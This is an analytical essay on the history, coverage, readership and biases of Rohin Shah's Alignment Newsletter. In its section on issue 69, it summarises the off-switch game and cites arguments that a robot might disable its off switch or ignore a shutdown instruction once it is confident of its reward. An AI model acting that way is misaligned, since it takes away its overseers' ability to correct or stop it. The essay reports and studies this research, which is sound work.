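| 17 to 18 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's decision to feature issue 13 |
| 18 to 19 | 37 | Continuing effects of the previous two weeks |
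| 30 to 31 | 36 | A blog post by Rosie Campbell about her favourite newsletters |

After the announcement, the biggest known boost came from one person's tweet. Shah did no further publicity because he doubted that the newsletter would suit most of the people he might reach that way. From 2019 to 2021, it grew entirely by word of mouth. It gained about 65 subscribers a month between April 2019 and April 2021 but, if the wiki's figure is right, only about 20 to 30 a month over the rest of 2021.

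The open rate fell, but the number of opens roughly doubled because the newsletter had nearly three times as many subscribers. If the original 889 subscribers had kept opening it at the same rate, the 2021 total would imply that the 1,554 who joined later opened it about a third of the time. That fits Shah's guess that the most interested people subscribe first. He also pointed out that people's interests change, and that many who lose interest stop opening the emails without unsubscribing. At the start of the pandemic, the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, with nothing in between, and he could not explain why.

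The percentages imply that about 90 to 130 people clicked on a link in a typical issue in 2019 and just under 100 in 2021, so almost all the growth was in people who opened the email without clicking a link. Shah was not too worried, since longer explanations gave people less reason to look up the original and shorter lists gave them fewer links to click. The figures leave out anyone who read the newsletter on a forum or Twitter.

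Shah knew little about who subscribed. In 2019 he picked 25 subscribers at random and found that he had met eight and heard of two more. Of the 25, four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, and three were students. Three more were interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI start-ups. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find the other five. He found it very hard to tell why any of them had subscribed, apart from the people he already knew.

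### Recruiting other writers

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write summaries in September 2018. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, joined soon afterwards and covered robustness and uncertainty. By April 2019 the three of them could not cover everything, especially now that the Alignment Forum had opened. Shah considered paying people to write summaries, letting anyone submit them, or writing a training guide for new contributors. He decided instead to summarise a smaller share of the literature, because coordinating a larger team and maintaining its standards would take too much work.

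Shah changed his mind within months. Over the summer of 2019 the newsletter came out only every two weeks, and he had a backlog of more than 100 articles. In August, in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019), he explained that he now had more important things to do and learned less from reading papers than he used to. He also had strong views by then, and thought he had become worse at seeing an article from its author's perspective. He hoped more writers would bring a wider range of opinions.

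Applicants had to write a sample summary and opinion, preferably on one of six listed articles. Shah expected this to take one to four hours. He wanted people who would probably write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month so that he could train them. Specialists in subjects the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification, could instead agree to cover new papers for six months. Contributors would get feedback, but he warned that it might be more about their writing than about AI safety. Pay was only a possibility at that stage, because he would need a grant and thought the paperwork and taxes might cancel out the time he saved.

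He took on six people and found them easier to train than he had expected. In September, CHAI announced in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) that everyone who helped could choose to be paid, and that the newsletter had eight active summarisers and standard procedures for their work. Georg Arndt, of the Future of Humanity Institute, took over publishing from Shah. Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, later helped with organisation.

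Under the new arrangement, the newsletter took less of Shah's time, and by November he was sending weekly issues again. In issue 74, five contributors wrote one summary each, on subjects from a poker program to a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car. Shah wrote the main entry, one other summary, his correction, and a notice about CHAI internships.

By April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah did not blame the scheme. Most recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they drifted away, and he had expected to need new people from time to time. Twenty summaries was also a fairly small commitment, since someone who wrote one a week could finish in under five months.

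Shah decided not to recruit again because he wanted a different sort of newsletter. It had become more about his own views and covered fewer articles, so he could write most of it himself. He was still happy to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries. Recruiting had solved the problem of publishing every week. He had also hoped it would bring a wider range of opinions, but that depended on the recruits continuing to write, and most of them had stopped.

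### The Mandarin and audio editions

Xiaohu Zhu offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin, and by April 2019 Shah was copying the translations to its main page. He hoped they would reach AI researchers in China.

Robert Miles recorded the audio edition, reading out the summaries and opinions. Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021) introduces him as a science communicator focused on AI safety. Issue 74, from November 2019, already linked to the audio edition, with a warning that the recording might not be up yet. Miles continued until the newsletter stopped, and his recording of the last issue is just under 17 minutes long.

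### The hiatus and the last issue

The newsletter had fallen behind its weekly schedule well before it stopped. When Shah published issue 145 in April 2021, a strictly weekly newsletter would have reached issue 157. He attributed the gap mostly to the summer of 2019. He published only 26 more issues over the next 41 weeks or so. Miles released his recording of issue 171, which covered a debate between Ngo and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on 23 January 2022.

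No issue followed for more than five months. In issue 172, which Miles released on 5 July, Shah apologised for the "long hiatus" and said that he had been very busy, but also that he was a bit tired of writing the newsletter and lacked motivation. He intended to start again but did not think he could promise an issue every week. The issue listed jobs, prizes and other announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed, including a postdoctoral position in Hadfield-Menell's laboratory, and contained no research summaries.

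Issue 173, *Recent language model results from DeepMind*, returned to the usual format, and Miles released it on 21 July 2022. Five of its six main entries were about research from DeepMind, where Shah had worked for well over a year. The sixth was about a guide to careers in alignment, which Shah now recommended over his own. Nothing in the issue suggested that it would be the last, and he did not give the three months' notice he had planned in 2019.

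No further issue has appeared. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), the full list of issues on the Alignment Forum, still ended at number 173 in November 2025, and the Alignment Newsletter Podcast still ended at the same number in April 2026.

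## What the newsletter selected and what it argued

Over time, the Alignment Newsletter covered fewer works, and Shah increasingly chose ones that fitted his own view of alignment, as he told readers in April 2021. Two years earlier, he had been in the field for only a year and a half, and his views were probably still changing every couple of months. They settled soon afterwards, and by 2021 he was working out details within a framework he trusted and had firm opinions about what other alignment researchers needed to know.

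The move to longer explanations had a similar effect, because it left room for fewer works just as the field was producing more. Shah warned that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field, though he still thought it was pretty good. He said other researchers would probably pick quite a different set of articles, especially academic ones.

### How Shah chose

Shah explained how he chose what to summarise in issue 149, in May 2021. He summarised a work if it had a new idea and he saw decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for a way it might help an alignment researcher. Because he wanted novelty, he usually passed over replications unless he had doubted the original result. Readers could therefore learn of a result without finding out whether anyone had managed to repeat it.

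At first he followed only a few subfields, especially reward learning, and tried to cover most of the good work in them. This favoured Berkeley, because CHAI's programme depended on reward learning. Later he became interested in too many subfields to keep up with, so he relied on quick judgements of how exciting a paper was likely to be. He still tried to summarise almost every good paper or post directly about alignment.

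He chose the highlights at the top of each issue by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them. He would probably not highlight practical tricks for training systems on human feedback, even though they might matter a great deal, because many researchers never train such systems. He asked readers not to treat his selection as a judgement of anyone's work.

Shah's summaries were also less neutral than their separation from his opinions suggests. He intended the authors to agree with each summary, but he usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the work, he kept it and typically disagreed in the opinion. Someone who read only the summary could not tell that a weak claim was missing, and might find the work more convincing than it was. Shah often let authors comment on a draft, which was a partial safeguard. They were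 usually happy with it overall and asked for specific corrections.

Shah left out some good work because he found it hard to follow. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he admitted that this often happened with agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason. MIRI did much of this work, so his coverage was thin where research differed most from CHAI's. When a reader asked for a yearly digest, he suggested starting from another writer's annual review of alignment literature, partly because it might list agent foundations papers he had missed. He later covered more of this work himself, and issues 127, 143 and 163 all led with it.

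### The rule against strong criticism

Shah decided at the start to keep strong criticism out of the public newsletter, mainly because his criticisms tended to be too harsh or to rest on a misunderstanding. If he had a bad impression of a paper, he estimated about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion of it. He thought this would be true of anyone who summarises other people's research, because authors have intuitions about why an approach will work that they don't include in their papers.

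The estimate is odd if taken literally. Someone with well-calibrated opinions should not expect a conversation to raise them on average, because if he did, he should already have raised them. If Shah's opinion rises by one point in nine conversations out of ten, it has to fall by nine points in the tenth, or else his first impressions were too low. Leaving out the criticism was one way to allow for low first impressions, but it did not tell readers how good he thought the work was.

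This rule is also in some tension with his reason for writing opinions, which was that authors overrate their own ideas. An enthusiastic author may change a reader's mind with good arguments or merely with enthusiasm, and Shah's 90% does not distinguish between the two.

Another reason was that the newsletter probably shaped the views of many people thinking about AI safety, so he wanted to give space to positions he disagreed with and avoid attacking a caricature of them. He also did not want to alienate people, even when his criticism was right.

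Shah acknowledged that the rule had drawbacks. Because he was not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give a false impression by accident. The newsletter would also do less to help researchers make progress by disagreeing. He accepted this because they could disagree on the Alignment Forum, by email, in person, or in the private edition for CHAI. One reader who commented on the retrospective thought the rule was sensible for a newsletter, but said it made him less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something. Shah knew of few mistakes in the newsletter and suspected that this was because he got so little feedback, which the rule may have reduced further.

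The private edition was a poor substitute for public disagreement. Shah's CHAI colleagues could read his harshest judgements, but the researchers he criticised never saw them and so could not respond. It also gave CHAI a franker guide to the literature than everyone else had.

The rule did not stop him from disagreeing. He wrote whole issues about single works or arguments, and the opinions in them could be direct. Four of these issues show how he handled ideas from Berkeley and elsewhere.

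### Issue 69: assistance games

In October 2019, Shah devoted an issue to *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, one of his doctoral supervisors. He later posted the text on the EA Forum. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* kept Russell's case against fixed objectives and his proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want. Shah rearranged the material for readers who already knew about AI safety and left out many arguments meant for newcomers.

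He also kept Russell's doubts about machines serving more than one person. If each person's machine serves only that person's preferences, inconsiderate people gain an advantage. For example, if Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws against such behaviour would have loopholes, which a very intelligent machine would find. But a machine that cared equally about everyone would leave its owner to help people in greater need, so nobody would buy it.

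In his commentary, Shah agreed with much of Russell's book but focused on where he disagreed. Russell expected powerful AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, such as in understanding language and in planning at different levels of detail. Shah could imagine that learning alone would be enough, and he thought OpenAI and DeepMind implicitly believed this. If they were right, giving a system the correct objective might not make it safe, because a learned system could pursue a different goal. A year before he joined DeepMind, Shah was closer to what he took to be its view of AI progress than to that of Russell, his supervisor.

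He also thought it was extremely hard to model exactly how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. A machine that is unsure of the objective may let people correct its mistakes, but he was not convinced that this would be enough. He was more hopeful than Russell about the problem of Harriet and Ivan, because he thought that if everyone had a very capable machine, people might keep punishing bad behaviour socially much as they do now.

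The same issue covered several papers behind the book, including "The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot can take an action worth u, switch itself off for 0, or wait and let a person choose between the two. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth max(u, 0), so the robot can never do better by acting first.

The answer changes if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

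 Suppose the robot believes that u is +10 with probability p, where p is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. Suppose also that the person decides wrongly with probability ε. Then

- acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) on average;
- waiting is worth 10(p − ε).

The robot should wait rather than act when ε < 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure of its action should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on how unsure it is, but a robot that is very unsure is not very useful.

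Shah objected that the game stops after one decision. In a longer game, the robot might disable the switch, do nothing harmful, and watch the person until it understood why she had wanted to turn it off. He did not think this outcome was obviously bad. He worried more about a robot that became confident of the wrong reward. Ryan Carey had shown that such a robot may ignore an instruction to shut down, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that any robot will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Shah replied that this is a problem only if the robot has learned the wrong thing. According to Shah, the book's answer was that a machine should never rule out any hypothesis about what people want. He thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

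Alignment Forum members left ten comments on the issue. Russell had no need to reply there, since he could speak to Shah at CHAI.

### Issue 80: AI that may be safe by default

In the 2019 retrospective, Shah described his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" as the idea he repeated most noticeably in the newsletter. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligent machine would probably pursue a goal that conflicted with human interests, and that people might get only one chance to prevent this. Shah noted that many researchers still accepted their view after a year of his newsletter.

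Shah set out the alternative in issue 80, in January 2020. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had interviewed him and three others who were fairly optimistic: Paul Christiano of OpenAI, the economist Robin Hanson, and Adam Gleave of CHAI. According to his summary, all four were unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought a sudden jump in capability unlikely. They also expected researchers to understand the problem better as AI improved, and the wider machine learning community to work on it once the evidence was clear.

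In his own interview, in August 2019, Shah estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people motivated by the long-term future. His main reason was that developers would see problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build a misaligned system. He also doubted that future systems would consist of a goal and a separate model of the world. The systems he knew looked more like collections of rules of thumb that happened to earn reward.

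Much of this depended on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if capabilities jumped suddenly, though he was very unsure of that number. His estimates imply that he gave a sudden jump at most about a one in seven chance, since 0.7 × 1/7 is already 10%. Someone who thought a jump likely could accept most of his reasoning and still be very worried.

The issue drew 75 comments on the Alignment Forum, the most in Shah's list of issues, while the next highest had 16. Shah was both a source and the person summarising it. He had worried about this situation in 2019 because nobody gave readers a fresh view of his own work. In the later interview with Wiblin, he still saw no especially compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default.

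### Issue 121: biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to forecast when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her 2020 draft report starts from biology. It estimates how much computation a human brain does, assumes that a model of roughly that scale could be transformative, and asks how much computation it would take to train one. For the versions based on neural networks, the requirement is roughly

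C = F × H × D

where F is the computation the model does per second of its own experience, H is how many of those seconds pass before it learns whether it did well, and D is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra then forecasts when somebody could afford C, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets.

The forecast is sensitive to H. If each example takes a thousand times longer, training needs a thousand times the computation, or about ten more doublings. If affordable computation doubled every two years, those doublings would make the forecast date about twenty years later. Cotra therefore gave weight to several values of H. She also considered comparisons with a human childhood, the human genome and the whole of evolution. Her median date was around 2050.

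Issue 121 explained Cotra's model at length, and Shah's opinion was unusually favourable. He adopted its forecast with a few changes, such as ignoring the comparison with the genome, and arrived at a median of about 2055. He again differed from Russell, who thought that AI still needed better ideas and disagreed with forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Shah was still using the model in the last issue, when he asked how DeepMind's Chinchilla result should change it.

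### Issue 127: Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. Most models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. But real agents are part of the world, and one can draw the boundary in several places. In a football match, for example, the agent could be a team or a single player. Garrabrant's framework describes each way of drawing the boundary.

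A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair:

A × E → W

Take someone who can leave a window open or shut it, on a day when it may rain.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Wet floor, fresh air | Dry floor, fresh air |
| **Shut** | Dry floor, stale air | Dry floor, stale air |

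An agent can ensure an outcome if it has an option that produces the outcome whatever the environment does, and can prevent an outcome if it has an option that rules the outcome out. Here the person can ensure a dry floor by shutting the window. She can prevent a wet floor but cannot ensure one, because that depends on the weather. She can both ensure and prevent fresh air, so she controls it.

The framework also describes observation in terms of choice. With only these two options, the person cannot respond to the rain. If she can also choose to shut the window only when it rains, or only when it does not, then she can observe the rain. The definitions do not refer to eyes or sensors, and they treat the agent and the environment symmetrically.

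Garrabrant developed much of this in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Shah left most of that out and explained what the definitions imply about choice and control. This made difficult work accessible to people outside agent foundations, though they could not check the theorems from his summary. The issue received no comments on the Alignment Forum, from Garrabrant or anyone else.

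### Coverage before and after the move

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from spring 2020, led with a post by the independent researcher John Wentworth. By issue 125, that November, the newsletter carried a note that Shah worked at DeepMind and was giving his personal views. If the job changed what he covered, the change should appear from about then.

From issue 54 onwards, Shah gave each issue a title that usually names its main subject. The table sorts all 120 titles and divides them at issue 125.

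| What the title concerns | Issues 54–124 (71 issues) | Issues 125–173 (49 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained models and scaling | 3 (4%): 87, 102, 113 | 13 (27%): 125, 136, 137, 140, 141, 144, 152, 156, 157, 162, 164, 165, 173 |
| Learning rewards or preferences | 9 (13%): 64, 69, 70, 79, 89, 100, 106, 110, 123 | 2 (4%): 155, 161 |
| DeepMind by name | None | 1 (2%): 173 |

The newsletter clearly moved away from CHAI's main subject and towards large models. The field's general turn to language models, after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, is a more likely reason than DeepMind. Issue 125 led with a paper on scaling by OpenAI researchers. Shah had also become more interested in what systems learn than in how to infer a reward, as his reply to Russell had already shown.

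Sorting titles is partly a matter of judgement, and one or two could go elsewhere. A title covers only the leading item and rarely names an institution, so this comparison would not show a rise in DeepMind papers further down the issue. A better test would be to count entries in the newsletter database by institution, adjusting for how much each laboratory published.

### DeepMind's models in the last issue

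Issue 173, from July 2022, looks most like the work of a DeepMind employee. Its first entry is about Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind (2021) had announced the previous December. Four more entries cover DeepMind research: the Chinchilla paper, a study of the risks of language models, a model called Retro that looks up text in a database, and agents that learn by following an expert.

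Shah reported unflattering results. Gopher beat the previous best result on 100 of 124 tasks, but larger models were little better at mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and sometimes worse. Larger versions of the basic model also gave more toxic replies to toxic remarks, though instructing the model to be respectful and polite removed this trend. Retro often matched or beat much larger models, but Shah pointed out that its inventors had tested it on tasks especially likely to benefit from looking things up.

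His opinions were gentler. He praised the work on learning from an expert for its careful experiments, and his comment on Chinchilla was about forecasting. He gave no opinion on Gopher or on the study of risks, though he noted that the study left out alignment risks and sent readers to another DeepMind paper for those.

The choice of subjects is harder to defend than the summaries. During the newsletter's break, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Issue 173 did not cover it, although it bore directly on alignment. The title *Recent language model results from DeepMind* suggests that Shah may have been working through a backlog one laboratory at a time. There was no later issue in which to cover the others.

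### The question of slant

In April 2019, more than a year before Shah changed jobs, a reader on the EA Forum suggested setting up a small, independent organisation to publish the newsletter. The reader preferred this to housing it at an existing institution because subscribers would worry less about getting "DeepMind (or whoever's) spin". Shah answered that an organisation would have high fixed costs and little benefit. The discussion turned to paying writers, and nobody pursued the point about slant.

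CHAI already had an interest in the newsletter before Shah moved to DeepMind. When he listed the newsletter's benefits in 2019, he included a strong reputation for himself and CHAI, which would give people good reason to listen to them. The private edition also served CHAI. After the move, DeepMind was the employer that could gain from his choices, and as a commercial laboratory it had more at stake in how people saw its models.

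The note about personal views did little to protect readers. It usefully disclosed where Shah worked, but colleagues can influence views that a person sincerely holds. He would naturally hear more about DeepMind's research and understand it better. If talking to authors raised his opinion of their work nine times out of ten, working beside them probably did too. The rule against strong criticism also made it difficult to tell whether he was going easy on his employer, since he went fairly easy on everyone.

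Better evidence supports him. He openly disagreed with Russell while Russell was supervising his doctorate. After the move, other contributors wrote some of the summaries, including the leading one in issue 125. Issue 172 advertised positions at OpenAI, Redwood Research and several universities but none at DeepMind. Above all, he already held his views on AI risk by August 2019, so he cannot have taken them from DeepMind.

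On this evidence, Shah's outlook shaped the newsletter more than his employer's interests did, at least until the last issue. That outlook may also be part of why he went to DeepMind. He had doubted the most pessimistic arguments and thought developers would fix problems as they appeared, which makes working alongside them more attractive.

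## What researchers and newcomers got from the newsletter

Shah chose what to cover in the Alignment Newsletter largely by his own view of the field, so its influence depends on who read it and how they used it. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he listed three main benefits: technical researchers learned about work outside their own subfield, people new to AI safety could learn without a mentor, and the newsletter improved the reputation of the field, CHAI and Shah himself.

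He started the newsletter for the first reason. He knew about the second but did not expect it to matter much, and after a year he was less sure of that. The effect on reputation surprised him more, because he had not expected so many subscribers. He hoped AI researchers elsewhere would see sensible writing about current systems next to the speculation about future ones, and conclude that he was not "some random outsider" criticising their work.

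Shah was fairly confident that the newsletter helped the field's reputation somewhat, but he would not have written it for that alone. He thought most of its value came from keeping researchers informed, though he was least sure of this benefit. He thought it entirely possible that the newsletter did not broaden any researcher's reading. Two years later, in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) wrote that he was as uncertain as before.

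### Subscribers and commenters

Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. People in the field did thank Shah, so he assumed they were getting something from it. His best explanation for the lack of comments was that he told readers things they had not known but agreed with as soon as he said them. He suspected, though, that people who agree so easily are not learning much.

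The 25 subscribers he picked at random and looked up in 2019 give a rough idea of how many people each benefit could have reached. At most six were the kind of reader he mainly wrote for, people in the existential risk community or sympathetic to it. Another six were students or people interested in AI and existential risk, who were the most likely newcomers. Six more were researchers with no public interest in existential risk, whose opinion of the field he might have improved. Six in 25 would be about 210 of the 889 subscribers, but with such a small sample the true number could be from about 100 to 390.

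One commenter estimated the number of newcomers another way, assuming that there are about 10,000 effective altruists, that 16% of them consider AI risk a top priority, and that half of those are thinking of a career in it. This gives roughly 1,000 people, close to the newsletter's total. Shah found this plausible but said that, in his experience, only 100 to 200 people seemed to be trying to enter the field.

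Six readers described in the comments what they got from the newsletter. Two used it to keep up with alignment research, and one of them did not know how else to find all the new papers and posts. Three others were not researchers in the field and wanted a general sense of it. One of the three planned to skim the archive if they ever took up the subject seriously, and another benefited mostly from summaries that drew on ideas from more familiar subjects.

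The sixth reader, a second-year college student, is the clearest case of someone learning without a mentor. The student looked up whatever was unclear in a summary and was gradually building a base of knowledge. Shah had suggested that some people might subscribe because understanding the jargon made them feel part of an elite, and the student cheerfully admitted that this might be true "at this point".

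These accounts show that the newsletter could do what Shah hoped for the first two groups, but not how often it did, since the commenters had all chosen to read a long post about it. Shah also thought that skimmers far outnumbered thorough readers, so a few skimmers in the comments did not mean that thorough readers were rare.

None of the six mentioned the field's reputation, but the newsletter certainly helped Shah's. The introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, published on a website for effective altruists, describes him as best known for the newsletter. But many effective altruists already took AI risk seriously, so this is weak evidence about AI researchers who did not.

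### Filan's survey

Better evidence came from a survey that Daniel Filan ran in June and July 2022 and described in *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Filan, 2022). Filan hosts AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. He first wanted to find out how useful the podcast was, then decided to ask about other resources too. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, helped him design and promote the survey. He also asked many other people to promote it, because he worried that respondents would be kinder to AXRP if they realised he was behind the survey.

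Respondents saw a list of 24 resources, including books, podcasts, courses, research agendas and conversations at conferences. They ticked the ones they had spent more than half an hour on and rated the usefulness of each from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also rated how likely they were to recommend each one, first to a friend who was getting into the field and had not read widely, then to someone paid to do alignment research. For these recommendation ratings, 0 meant a chance of up to 20% and 4 meant at least 80%.

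An error in the survey program ruined the ratings of anyone who pressed the "back" button and changed an answer. Filan had background information from 139 people but usable ratings from only 99. Of those 139 people, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career, 51 spent some time solving technical alignment problems, and 30 were paid to do alignment research, with some people in more than one group.

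Filan calculated a resource's total usefulness by multiplying its average rating by the number of people who rated it. He published only the top scores because he did not want to "name and shame" the rest, so some of the newsletter's scores in this table are upper limits. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Group | Newsletter's total usefulness | Newsletter's average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
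| All respondents | 117 ± 7 (fifth) | 2.5 or lower |
| Trying to enter the field | 76 ± 6 (second) | 2.7 or lower |
| Solving alignment problems | 42 ± 5 (fourth) | 2.6 ± 0.3 (fifth) |
| Paid alignment researchers | 19 or lower | 3.2 ± 0.4 (second) |

The recommendations look quite different.

| Who would recommend it to whom | Newsletter | Some of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals to other professionals | 3.0 ± 0.5 (joint third) | Conversations with researchers 3.7, AXRP 3.3 |
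| Professionals to newcomers | 2.8 or lower | AGI Safety Fundamentals course 3.7, Robert Miles's videos 3.4 |
| Newcomers to newcomers | 2.6 or lower | Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp 4.0 (two ratings), AGI Safety Fundamentals 3.7, Miles's videos 3.4 |

Among people trying to enter the field, the newsletter had the second-highest total score, after the 80,000 Hours podcast. The next four resources were within 12 points of it, so that ranking is uncertain. Dividing totals by averages gives at least 28 newsletter users in this group and about 21 users of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, but the course's users found it more useful on average.

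Many newcomers read the newsletter, but neither they nor the professionals put it among the best resources for people new to the field. This fits with Shah's statement that he wrote for researchers and left jargon unexplained. Its readers probably also saw that a weekly list of new work is an odd place to start learning a subject.

The survey began during the newsletter's five-month break, so some people who had found the newsletter useful may also have hesitated to recommend it because it seemed to have stopped. But professionals were fairly willing to recommend it to each other, so the break is unlikely to be the whole reason they did not favour it for newcomers.

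Filan has since said it is hard to draw firm conclusions from the survey because of who chose to take it and how vague some of the questions were. The list of resources also had gaps. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind pointed out that he had left out her list of AI safety resources, and said a rating would have helped her decide whether to keep it up to date.

### How many researchers read it

Shah commented under the results that he did not know what to make of them. The newsletter had a high total score and probably took less time to read than some of the resources ranked above it, so it seemed a good use of readers' time. But he calculated from the scores that at most 6 of the 30 paid researchers and 16 of the 51 people solving alignment problems had rated it. This seemed low to him, and he took it as evidence that the newsletter was not serving its main purpose.

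Filan's figures probably understate the newsletter's reach because of the lost data. In his background data, 109 people said they were interested in alignment research, but only 99 people left usable ratings, so the groups of 30 and 51 probably include people whose ratings were missing. If he lost the same share of ratings in every group, he had them for about 21 of the 30 and 36 of the 51. The newsletter would then have reached up to 28% of the paid researchers and about 44% of the larger group.

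By Shah's method, at most 6 paid researchers rated the newsletter, compared with about 9 who rated conversations with other researchers at conferences and 8 who rated AXRP, so its count was low but not strikingly so. Among people solving alignment problems, the newsletter had 16 readers, slightly more than the 14 or so who rated conversations. The few paid researchers who read it rated it very highly, but an average of at most six ratings is weak evidence.

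Even with the correction, most paid researchers in the survey had not spent half an hour on the newsletter. Many of them may have entered the field after the newsletter's busiest years. Still, this is far from Shah's belief in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading it.

### The risk of an information cascade

If nearly everyone did read the newsletter, it could also do harm. The one danger Shah took seriously was an information cascade, in which researchers would all come to believe something because they had read it in the newsletter, then become far too confident because everyone else believed it too.

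Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher has no view on a claim, the newsletter endorses it, and the newsletter is right about such claims 70% of the time. After reading the newsletter, she should be 70% confident. If she instead hears the claim from three colleagues, she may not realise that they all got it from the newsletter, and may treat each of them as an independent source that is right 70% of the time. The odds in favour of the claim would then be (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and she would become 93% confident, even though her colleagues gave her no more evidence than the newsletter would have.

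Shah was not very worried, because the newsletter contained so much that he doubted a single idea could spread widely through it. Some people would forget any given one. He thought only big ideas that he kept repeating could cause a problem, and even his opposition to Bostrom and Yudkowsky had left many researchers unconvinced. He also thought established researchers would not adopt a big idea solely because others believed it, although they might give others' opinions too much weight.

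If readers forget most of what is in the newsletter, they are less likely to all make the same mistake, but they also learn less from it.

A reader replied that the risk was very low. The newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinion from the views of a paper's authors, which discouraged uncritical agreement, and people in this field were unusually alert to information cascades. The reader also thought some agreement was desirable, because if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, either the field was failing to settle its questions or Shah was leaving out the ideas it might settle on. The reader suggested having two contributors give different opinions on the same paper, which would probably stop a cascade about it.

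Shah answered that he hoped people would accept his opinions when he was right, and that the danger was in the cases where he was wrong. He was not convinced that labelling an opinion as his own was enough protection. Readers know that a journalist is separate from the people in the story, yet he often saw them agree uncritically with what journalists wrote. Those readers are mostly not experts, but a researcher reading about someone else's subfield is not much of an expert either. He agreed that the field's alertness to cascades helped and said it was his main reason for not worrying, though he wasn't confident it was enough.

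Filan's figures make a cascade among professional researchers look less likely than it did in 2019. Shah's comparison with journalism suggests newcomers were at greater risk, because they were less able to spot his mistakes. The protection the reader recommended also weakened as most of the other contributors stopped writing.

### Richard Ngo's curriculum

People who had worked on the newsletter made the two resources that professionals most wanted newcomers to use. Miles made the videos and also read at least 100 issues aloud for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. Ngo, who had offered to write summaries in 2018, designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. The newsletter could therefore have influenced newcomers indirectly, through its contributors' other work.

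The course began because newcomers kept leaving a Cambridge reading group on technical AI safety papers when they could not follow the discussion. Dewi Erwan, who went on to run the course, developed a curriculum with Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. In *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo (2021) reports that the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Groups of four to six people met every week for an hour and a half to discuss set readings.

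Shah's writing had a modest place in the early syllabus, judging by the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of it. The optional readings include issue 69 of the newsletter, on Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Shah's summary of Cotra's forecast. Another is his summary of a report by Eric Drexler, who argued that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent. The required readings for the second week include one of Shah's essays, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*

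By the end of 2021, Ngo had made that essay optional. A participant in the first round of the course noticed the change and did not object, having found the essay unconvincing. But before the course, this participant had assumed that any superintelligent AI must pursue a goal, because developers train AI systems on objectives, and all the required readings for that week now seemed to assume the same. Ngo agreed that newcomers should consider whether this was true and said he had not found a reading he was fully satisfied with. He then added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, so newcomers would still encounter the question Shah had raised.

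The same thing happened with Cotra's forecast, which the 2021 course introduced through an essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The weekly readings in the 2022 version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, include no newsletter issues, but the lists of further reading include two papers by Shah.

Over the same period, assistance games, CHAI's best-known idea, became less prominent in the course. A summary of them was required reading on the early list. In 2021, Ngo still explained the idea in his introduction to the week on learning from humans. A year later he had moved the original paper to the further readings, where it came last for that week. In his notes, he acknowledges that assistance games might work even for tasks people cannot evaluate, but objects that the theoretical case for this needs "implausibly accurate models" of how rational people are. Shah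 had raised much the same difficulty in his early research and again in his review of Russell's book.

Ngo's core readings in both years included a post from DeepMind's safety blog in which Krakovna and colleagues explained specification gaming, so DeepMind's ideas were reaching newcomers without the newsletter.

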